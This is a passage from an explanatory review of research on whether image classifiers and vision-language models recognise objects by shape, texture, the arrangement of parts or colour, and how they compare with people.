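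Geirhos and colleagues suspected that classifiers rely on texture because they are trained on ImageNet, where a network can do well without using the arrangement of an object's parts. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. To make texture useless for classification, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on the repainted pictures, the small-patch network scored only 10.0% on them by the same measure, while a full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

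This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%. A version trained on both kinds of picture, then on the ordinary ones alone, reached 76.7%. The network's architecture stayed the same, so the texture bias must have come at least partly from the training pictures.

### Objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test was unfair to the networks. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only the middle. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so it receives more evidence for the texture category even if it has no preference for texture. An appendix to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing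 Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this. Removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the "textures" carry over colour, pieces of contour and parts of silhouettes. For example, a network that answers "bottle" for the bottle texture may have recognised the shape of a small bottle. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that their textures could contain such local shapes, but they scored such an answer as a choice of texture.

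The last of these objections is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. The icons might have inflated the human score somewhat, but they cannot fully explain people's shape bias, since Landau's participants favoured shape without them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to recognise. In one, an elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard almost completely. They also criticise the formula for shape bias. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second is right ten times as often on both.

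Under this formula, a network's shape bias can rise even when it recognises fewer shapes. If its shape answers fall from 200 to 150 and its texture answers fall from 600 to 150, its shape bias rises from 25% to 50%. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they gradually reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

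### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one feature of a photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They assembled 800 photographs, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 recognised with confidence, from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, meaning short contours and small parts, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.

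Twenty people took part. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, in only one of its versions, and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table shows each observer's accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of their accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
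| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Shuffling small pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied only on texture should still have classified the images well. But the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a texture bias.

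Their data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Because the shuffle is harsher, a network should lose more accuracy from it even if it relies equally on both features. Comparing people and networks on the same treatment is safer. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture far more than people do. It also depended far more on local shape.

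Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these may confuse a network more than a person. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which could have prepared networks for the test. Still, the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, and the one with modern training retained more than twice as much accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Modern training did not help every design, since EfficientNet did worse on that shuffle than the basic ResNet-50.

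CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, came closest to people on both features. Learning from language may lead a network to use the features people use, but CLIP also learned from many more pictures than the other networks, so the table doesn't show which difference explains the result.

The cues a network relies on also vary with its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on overhead photographs of land, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more than it did with everyday objects, and disrupting the shape reduced it less. Relying on texture is reasonable here, because a field has no characteristic outline and its surface is often the best clue to what it is. Texture bias is an error only where texture is a poor guide to the category, or where the goal is to resemble people.

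### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that avoids images in which shape and texture conflict. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Kim and colleagues used 300 source pictures per category to make 6,000 images, each containing either the shape or the texture with as little as possible of the other.

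They asked 88 people to identify images from this new set and from the cue-conflict set, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For textures, agreement was 0.80 on the new images and only 0.29 on the cue-conflict images. For shapes, it was 0.98 and 0.73. Convolutional networks also did better on the new images. When they could give any of their 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, compared with 46% and 63% for the new images.

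Kim and colleagues score a network by averaging 1/rank across images, where rank is the correct label's position among all the network's answers. If the correct label comes first for one shape image, second for another and fourth for a third, the network's shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. They calculate texture sensitivity the same way. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference, but they also report the sensitivities, so readers can see when a network with a high preference recognises images poorly.

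By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. When Kim and colleagues compared 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Large CLIP-type networks preferred shape on the new benchmark, but the old test gave no consistent result for them.

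Kim and colleagues validate their benchmark partly by checking that it gives the results they expect. For example, they assume that training a network to resist tiny malicious changes to images should not make it favour shape. After such training, the old test shows a large shift towards shape and theirs shows none. They count this as evidence for their benchmark, but it is evidence only if their assumption is right.

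A larger limitation is that the shape images and the texture images come from different categories. The benchmark measures how well a network can recognise a clock from its shape and a strawberry from its surface, but not what the network would call a clock with a strawberry's surface. A person may recognise elephant skin and still call an elephant-skinned cat a cat. So a network could get a neutral score on REFINED-BIAS and still strongly tend to follow texture when shape and texture conflict.

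Researchers still disagree about whether networks are more biased towards texture than people are. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), which introduced 120,000 images of three-dimensional objects with substituted textures, reports that they are.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the claim that classifiers are biased towards texture. He argues that the bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or altered training pictures will not fix it. In his view, small filters capture fine local detail more readily than distant relations, and pooling discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. He adds in the abstract that what others present as evidence of shape bias is usually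 evidence of reliance on local fragments. Burgert and colleagues similarly found a heavy reliance on local shape, though they don't regard it as unchangeable.

Kayyam's own experiment used images 28 pixels square. In the 5,000 training images, every square contained a grating of parallel lines and every circle contained dots. Size and position varied at random. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, texture or both. He then tested it on squares with dots, circles with gratings, textures without a shape, and shapes without a texture.

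The networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed, but when the two conflicted, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam restricted the texture to the object and left the background neutral, so the complaint that texture had filled the background in the original test does not apply to his result.

But this experiment doesn't show that the architecture causes the bias. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a plain network with no convolution, and texture alone consistently beat shape alone across the comparison. If networks without convolution have the same bias, convolution can't be its only source. A simpler explanation is that the task made texture easy and shape unnecessary. A grating repeats all over the object, so almost any small part of the object is enough to identify it, whereas telling a circle from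 a square requires finding the right stretch of outline. Once the network has learned the texture, its loss is close to zero, so learning the shape as well would barely reduce it.

A better way to test for an architectural defect is to see whether a network can learn shape when texture doesn't help. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* reports this test on similarly simple images. The networks first showed a bias towards colour and texture. The researchers then trained them on plain grey figures to tell horizontal rectangles from vertical ones, or L shapes from T shapes. They reasoned that failure would suggest a defect in the architecture, while success would mean that the networks had merely taken a shortcut before. The networks succeeded, which rules out a general inability to learn shape. But an L and a T are very simple shapes, and networks might still be unable to learn others.

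Kayyam has some evidence that architecture influences which features a network learns first. When he changed a convolutional network so that only a few of its units could be active at a time, it relied more on shape, even though the data and the loss stayed the same. The effect did not carry over to textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, so he presents it only as a proof of principle. The stronger claim, that training cannot remove the bias, is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 whose shape bias rose to 81%. Kayyam answers that such training changes the network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and that its effect wears off when the images change.

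### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are newer systems that can answer questions about pictures. They combine an image network, often a version of CLIP, with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed many of these models the original cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, which is far above ResNet-50's 22% and mostly above the roughly 60% of a CLIP network on its own, but well below the human 96%.

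The wording of the question made some difference. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by asking for the shape or the texture and by having another language model search for more effective prompts. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and identify the texture.

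The image networks inside these systems pass on information about both shape and texture, but in the three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined closely, the language model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. In one of them, the second most likely answer was usually an unrelated category rather than the category indicated by the other feature.

Training with captions or other text may push networks towards shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), classifiers trained with language guidance relied much less on texture than standard ones when tested on conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

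The systems in the 2024 study, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old, though researchers were still reusing their scores in 2025. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent, freely downloadable models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on seven related conflicts. The one most like shape against texture combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the picture that supplied the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B.

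These models still use fine detail more than people do, but the figures don't directly measure shape bias, because a sharp outline is also fine detail and people see more of the coarse picture when an image is small or far away. The models also differed from one another in ways that people generally do not. When the researchers printed the name of one object across a picture of another, the share of answers that matched the picture ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% within the Qwen3.5 family alone, compared with 67.5% for people.

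### Whether people and networks favour shape for the same reason

A network could match the human score but reach it in a different way. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this by teaching people and networks new categories and seeing which features they learned. The images were artificial figures made of coloured patches. Each of the five categories had its own overall shape and a second feature. This second feature was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place in one experiment, the colour of one segment of the figure in another, and the average size of the patches in a third.

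Both features were clearly visible, and at first either was enough to identify the category every time. The 25 people in each experiment learned the shapes and apparently nothing else. When the test images had the second feature but no coherent shape, people scored between 20% and 24%, where guessing gives 20%. A ResNet-50 relied mainly on the second feature.

Malhotra and colleagues then changed the training images so that shape identified the category in only 80% of them, while the second feature still did so in all of them. People kept using shape and stayed at chance on the second feature, whereas the network came to rely on the second feature almost exclusively.

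When the figures had no consistent shape, people still failed to learn the single patch or the coloured segment, and got only 52.4% right using patch size, so competition from shape was not why they missed these features. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. Performance on the patch and the segment remained at chance. The network learned all of these features easily. The researchers suggest that limited working memory is part of the explanation, since a person has to pick out the right segment among five and remember which colour goes with which category. People did quickly learn the figure's overall colour, a feature that covered the whole figure.

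This raises a problem for premise 1 as well as premise 3. People in these experiments ignored the most informative feature available, apparently because of a habit or a limited capacity rather than because the feature was irrelevant. The network used whatever predicted the labels, as a good abstracter should according to the argument, and this made it behave unlike a person.

The study also tests Kayyam's prediction that a trained shape bias will wear off. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiments with the ResNet-50 that had trained on stylised pictures. It used shape more than the ordinary version did, but it switched to the second feature when that was more predictive. It did so even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. The frozen layers must therefore have already carried information about the second feature, which the last layer only had to learn to use.

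Adults have spent a lifetime naming things by shape, so comparing them with a network trained on one collection of pictures may be unfair. Malhotra and colleagues accept that people may have learned the shape bias in early childhood, but argue that people kept it in a new setting where it no longer helped, and the networks did not keep it.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to produce a shape bias by imitating how human vision develops. Newborns see a blurry, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a schedule for altering training pictures. Early in training, the pictures were blurred and close to grey, and only their stronger patterns of light and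 dark remained. These limits were then gradually relaxed.

They trained several versions of ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures from 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, just above the 0.88 that children aged four to six score on the same images. The shape-bias figures are medians across the 16 categories, so they are not strictly comparable with the pooled scores of Geirhos and colleagues.

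As training progressed, the balanced network gave shape answers on a growing share of the images, so the gain did not come merely from losing the ability to recognise textures, which would also have raised the score under the formula. The same alterations in random order produced a weaker shape bias. Earlier researchers had mostly imitated the blur of infant vision, but blur contributed little. On one set of training pictures, blur alone raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while limited contrast alone raised it to 0.73. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts tend to mark an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture.

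This makes it plausible that people's shape bias comes partly from poor early eyesight, but it is not direct evidence about children. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the schedule as a faithful copy of what infants see. They also did not repeat Malhotra's test, in which a network with a shape bias learns new categories that some other feature predicts better, so this bias might disappear as quickly as the one learned from stylised pictures.

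One experiment tested whether a high shape-bias score reflects a general ability to recognise shapes. It used scenes whose elements together form the outline of something else, such as a cat made of buildings. The network tuned for shape recognised 36.2% of these hidden shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The network trained on stylised pictures recognised only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the cue-conflict images.

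## Whole-object shape: whether classifiers use the arrangement of parts

A network can rely more on shape than on texture and still not represent an object's overall form. Suppose someone cuts up a silhouette of a bear and puts the pieces back in the wrong places, with a paw where the head was. The ears, paws and snout are still there, so the picture keeps most of its local shape, but it has lost its global shape. A network that labels a picture "bear" whenever it detects round ears and a broad paw will give that label to both the original silhouette and the rearranged one.

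The same network could do well on the cue-conflict test, because if a picture combines the shape of a bear with the texture of a bottle, "bear" counts as a shape answer even if the ears alone prompted it. The shuffled photographs of Burgert and colleagues also don't establish whether an observer uses the arrangement of parts. People lost almost no accuracy on the version with large pieces, presumably because a shuffled photograph still shows fur, eyes and whole paws. A better test would use pictures in which the parts alone don't identify the object.

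### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

Early results were promising. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs had become sensitive to shape without being trained specifically for it. The networks also predicted people's judgements of shape on several sets of test images and named about 40% of silhouettes correctly. But an intact silhouette preserves both local and global shape, so the networks could have relied on either.

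Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate the use of local features from the use of overall form in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but they classified some silhouettes correctly. In the last experiment, the researchers disrupted the overall form of objects while preserving local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the local contours and kept the overall form, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

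Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks had no access to global shape. They also described a difficulty with such conclusions, which they called the latency problem. A network may contain information about shape that has no effect on its answers because some other feature predicts the labels better. Silhouettes remove texture but leave local shape, which could still keep any information about the whole shape from affecting the network's answers.

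Baker returned to the question in 2022 with James Elder of York University. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This made people worse at recognising the objects but had little effect on the networks. According to Nanowerk's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), Elder concluded that deep convolutional networks lack people's configural shape perception, which depends on how the parts are arranged. The method doesn't work for symmetrical shapes, because flipping half of one leaves it unchanged. Plain black silhouettes can also hide small differences in arrangement.

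### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Fenil Doshi and three colleagues at Harvard avoided both problems in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They made pairs of pictures in which the two pictures in each pair use the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An observer can therefore tell the two animals apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

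The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. At each step, the model estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like, for example, a wolf, and what to remove from a rearranged copy to make it look more like an elephant. The researchers put the pieces of the second estimate back in their original places, added the two estimates together and used the sum to update the picture. After many steps, the pieces looked like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background and show nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

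A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals. For N pairs, the configural shape score is

CSS = (number of pairs with both pictures correct) / N.

Both answers must be correct because a network that ignores the arrangement completely gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it gets at most one right. It could classify half of all the pictures correctly and still score zero. Random guessing gets each picture right one time in nine, so it gets both right one time in 81, or about 1.2%.

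Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks on 72 pairs. The table shows four of them.

| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs recognised, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | From labels, with filters limited to 33 by 33 pixels | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | From labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | By matching different crops of a picture, without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
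| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | By matching pictures with captions | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |

SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while the best networks came close to the human level. To measure that level, people were shown each picture for three-quarters of a second, then visual noise for half a second, and then chose from nine icons.

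With 72 pairs, each pair changes a score by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers therefore made 1,440 pairs and tested all the networks again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Unfamiliarity with black paint doesn't explain the low scores either, since even low-scoring networks could classify single pictures from the set.

Although the pieces are identical, the joins between them differ, so a network might recognise a wolf from a small pattern that appears only where two particular pieces touch. BagNets test this possibility because they combine evidence from small windows that can straddle a join but cover little more. The best of them scored 5.5%, so patterns up to 33 pixels across are not enough, though larger ones might be. For example, a network could do well by recognising a head spread over four pieces and ignoring the rest of the animal. A high score therefore shows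 sensitivity to arrangement over a fair distance, but not necessarily to the whole outline.

### How the successful networks do it

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block some of these exchanges and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this to DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 16 rows of 16 patches. In one condition, each patch in a chosen layer could receive information only from patches within one or two horizontal or vertical steps. At two steps, this leaves 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself. In the opposite condition, each patch could receive information only from patches beyond that distance. In both conditions, the extra vector used for classification could still receive information from all patches.

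Restricting attention to near neighbours sharply lowered the score, especially in the middle layers. Removing the near neighbours and keeping the distant patches made almost no difference. Each piece of an anagram is at least four patches wide, so a patch that can attend only two steps away mostly gets information from its own piece. The vision transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches, which fits its lower score.

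The researchers conclude that interactions over more than two patches are necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's success. The evidence that they are necessary is good, but the experiment doesn't show that they are sufficient, because it altered one layer at a time and left the short-range interactions in all the other layers intact.

A second analysis also included networks without attention. It tested whether a network represents two pictures more similarly when they are made of the same pieces but show different animals, or when they show the same animal but are made of different pieces. In its early layers, EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, represented pictures with the same pieces more similarly. By the late layers, it represented pictures of the same animal more similarly, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. ResNet-50 represented pictures with the same pieces more similarly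 in every layer. By this measure, EVA-CLIP abstracts from the pieces to the animal as premise 3 requires, and ResNet-50 does not.

How a network records position also matters. Some vision transformers build position into attention itself instead of adding position embeddings to the patches, so the match between two patches depends on the distance and direction between them. These variants, also trained on labels, scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version. If their training was otherwise similar, labels alone can produce considerable sensitivity to arrangement. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract, is therefore too sweeping when it reports that vision transformers trained on labels "fail" the test. Its new finding is that high-scoring networks preserve the spatial layout of the patches into deeper layers,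 while distant parts of the picture increasingly influence how each patch is represented.

The researchers attribute the strong results of DINOv2 and SigLIP to their training. DINOv2 learns to give a small crop of a picture the same output as a larger crop, which rewards it for relating a part to the whole. SigLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which describe a whole scene rather than one patch of fur. This explanation is plausible, but the 86 networks also differ in size and number of training pictures, and nobody trained a set of them that differed only in the objective.

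### Why a higher shape bias hardly helps

Three methods known to raise a network's shape bias had almost no effect on the anagram score. They were training on repainted pictures, training on images altered to fool the network, and allowing only the most active units in each layer to pass on their output. A restriction like the last one had made Kayyam's network rely more on shape. If the anagram result applies there too, the network was probably relying more on local shape.

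Repainting a photograph of a bear replaces the fur but leaves the ears and paws recognisable. A network can therefore learn to classify repainted pictures from local contours, without learning how they fit together. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures, the maps often highlighted small fragments of the object. Unlike shape bias, the anagram score doesn't rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

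The two measures are still related, with a correlation of 0.64 across all the networks, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Lu and colleagues' network, which the study did not include, did far better on hidden outlines than the network trained on repainted pictures, so some ways of raising shape bias may do more for global shape than others.

### Shading and unusual viewpoints

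Anagrams test the arrangement of parts on a flat surface, but real objects have depth. An elephant seen from behind has a rather uninformative outline, and shading helps to show what it is. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes a widely held view that people build an internal description of how an object's features relate in space, which they can use from many angles.

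*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a May 2026 study by Baker and others, tested whether networks do something similar. The researchers took 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and helmets, and rendered each from 12 angles. They applied each of 100 textures to every view. One version of each image kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other. A flat version kept only the outline, filled with texture, so it also lost the contours inside the object.

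Students identified the shape correctly in 87% of the flat images and 92% of the shaded ones, while five networks averaged 35% and 46%. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers told only the people to name the shape. But even if every texture answer counted as correct, the networks would reach only about 61% on the flat images. With shading, all five networks gave more shape answers than texture answers. Earlier tests that used bare outlines therefore lacked a cue that helps networks more than it helps people.

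The effect of shading also depended on the angle of view. People scored 95% with or without shading when objects were seen from the front or side, but shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% when objects faced away. For the networks, shading raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on the familiar front and side views and by 8 on the unfamiliar views from behind. The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, which helps most when it resembles the training photographs.

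That explanation fits the data, but people scored so high on familiar views that shading could hardly improve their scores. This could explain part of the difference between people and networks.

The researchers also gave a vision transformer extra training on shaded images from familiar angles only, with textures that didn't help identify the shape. It then classified flat images from unfamiliar angles with 97.2% accuracy, better than people. But the training and test images showed the same 100 objects, which makes the result less impressive. An object's outline from behind is also roughly a mirror image of its outline from the front, so the network may have needed little knowledge of three-dimensional form.

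A version in which only the last layer was trained gives better evidence of whether the network already contained information about shape. It scored 92.4% on shaded images from unfamiliar angles and 77.9% on flat ones. The earlier layers must therefore already have contained much of that information, even though the network had made less use of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the information was local or global.

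### Whether feed-forward networks can represent global shape

Vision transformers of the kind tested here are feed-forward, meaning that they pass information from the first layer to the last without loops. SigLIP's score of 77.8% therefore refutes the claim that no feed-forward network can use the global arrangement of parts. At least for flat pictures, it also counts against the shading study's suggestion that current networks probably cannot do configural processing.

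The narrower claim about convolutional networks is still open. The conclusions of 2018 hold up well for networks like AlexNet and VGG-19, and ResNet-50 did badly on the anagrams. But none of the 86 networks was a convolutional network trained to match pictures with captions, so the results can't show whether convolution or training on labels caused the poor performance. The study of shading has a similar problem separating architecture from training data. Its least texture-biased network was a vision transformer with attention across the whole image, and its most texture-biased was a transformer with attention limited to local windows, but the least biased network had also trained on about 300 times as many images.

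Baker and colleagues had also suspected that networks do not distinguish an object's outer boundary from other edges. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the vision transformers studied, a newer type of network, represented which parts of an image belong to an object and which to the background. Several still did so when the researchers randomised the textures. The older networks seemed to lack this ability, though it is only a step towards recognising an object's form.

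Vision-language models give mixed results. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them with seven people on pictures that require combining scattered cues. In photographs reduced to sparse black-and-white patches, the best model named 88% of the animals and people named 71%. The researchers had first discarded more than half of these pictures, including those in which people could not recognise the animal.

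The results were very different for pictures in which an image generator had blended the form of an animal into an unrelated scene. People found 80% of the animals, and the best model found 5%. The percentages for people are rough, since seven people gave only about 35 answers for each kind of picture, but sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the models' poor results either. Three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, across all the kinds of picture, and scored between 18% and 30%, compared with 67% for the people.

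The models described the style of the surrounding scene correctly more than 90% of the time. They may represent the hidden animal but report only the more obvious picture, as Gavrikov and colleagues found with shape and texture, or they may not represent the animal at all. Tests that score only a model's written answer cannot show which is true.

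## Colour: when it is irrelevant and when it is not

Colour is irrelevant to some categories but not to others. A car is still a car after someone repaints it, but colour is one of the best ways to tell a lemon from a lime, and a diagnosis from stained tissue may depend on it. People who argue that classifiers abstract usually treat colour as a feature to be dropped, which is right only for categories like "car".

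The reason a classifier gives the same answer when colours change also matters. A pixel records roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Suppose a lemon reflects 80% of red light, 70% of green and 10% of blue, and a lime reflects the same shares of green and blue but only 40% of red.

| Fruit | Light (red, green, blue) | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | White: 100, 100, 100 | 80, 70, 10 |
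| Lime | White: 100, 100, 100 | 40, 70, 10 |
| Lemon | Blue-green: 50, 100, 100 | 40, 70, 10 |

The last two pixels are identical, so a classifier that uses raw pixel values will label the third fruit a lime. One that ignores colour can't use the difference between the fruits in any light. A better method is to discount the lighting. If a white plate in the same picture has pixel values of 50, 100 and 100, dividing the lemon's values by the plate's gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which are the lemon's own proportions. People do something similar, called colour constancy, so a lemon still looks yellow under most lamps. Even with perfect colour constancy, a classifier would have to learn to use colour for lemons and limes but not for cars.

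### Colour in human recognition

In 1999 the psychologists Tanaka and Presnell proposed that colour helps people recognise an object mainly when the object is colour-diagnostic, meaning that it has a typical colour. *The use of conceptual components in language production*, a study of brain activity, gives bananas and tennis balls as examples of colour-diagnostic objects, and cars and butterflies as objects for which colour is more peripheral.

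Later experiments mostly support the proposal. According to *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, people recognise objects faster and more accurately in their typical colours than in other colours or in black and white, especially when the objects are strongly colour-diagnostic. *Coding of Visual Object Features and Feature Conjunctions in the Human Brain* cites evidence that a wrong colour, such as purple for a banana, can slow recognition. In *The Color “Fruit”*, pictures of bananas, lemons and oranges benefited most when people were primed with the fruit's own colour.

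*What flowers do we like?* cites a meta-analysis in which colour helped people somewhat even in recognising objects that have no typical colour, and helped more with natural objects than with artificial ones. So people don't generally ignore colour, though they can often recognise objects without it.

### Accuracy in greyscale

Burgert and colleagues also used greyscale photographs in their experiment that suppressed one feature at a time. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

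| Observer | Accuracy kept in greyscale |
|---|---|
| People | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 98.4% |
| Vision transformer | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4% |
| ConvMixer | 89.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9% |

People lost almost no accuracy, although they saw each picture only briefly. This is compatible with Tanaka and Presnell's proposal, because the categories were things like cars, cats and ovens, few of which have a typical colour. The experiment measured accuracy rather than speed, so it could have missed a small delay.

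Most of the networks lost a little more. EfficientNet hardly needed colour, although it had relied heavily on local shape. Some of the loss was in confidence, because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability. When the researchers took the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50's score rose from 92.4% to 94.4%.

They also examined all 1,000 ImageNet categories separately. In 94.2% of them, the network depended more on local shape than on colour. It relied unusually heavily on colour for categories including sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains. Unlike bananas, these objects have no typical colour, which suggests that the network was not using colour where people would find it most helpful. But nobody tested people on the same categories.

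Medical images gave a very different result. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical collections, and testing on greyscale images substantially reduced accuracy for most of them. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays, which were already grey. They attribute the result to the importance of colour in diagnosing skin and tissue samples. The test shows that these networks used colour, but not that the task requires it, since a network trained on grey images might have learned to use other features.

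### Shifted hues

Greyscale removes colour, whereas a hue shift replaces it with a false one. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, so shifting every hue by 120 degrees turns red things green, green things blue and blue things red. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues trained networks on eight image collections and tested them on images with hues shifted all around the wheel. The table gives, for three of the collections, accuracy on normal images, then average accuracy on the shifted ones. "Varied colours" means the researchers randomly altered the colours of the training images.

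| Network | Flowers | Car models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8%, 13.4% | 76.5%, 55.6% | 69.7%, 54.7% |
| Ordinary, varied colours | 68.8%, 68.4% | 80.6%, 80.7% | 69.4%, 67.1% |
| Colour-equivariant | 68.4%, 33.3% | 77.1%, 68.2% | 70.0%, 62.3% |
| Colour-equivariant, varied colours | 71.7%, 71.4% | 80.3%, 80.3% | 69.4%, 68.7% |

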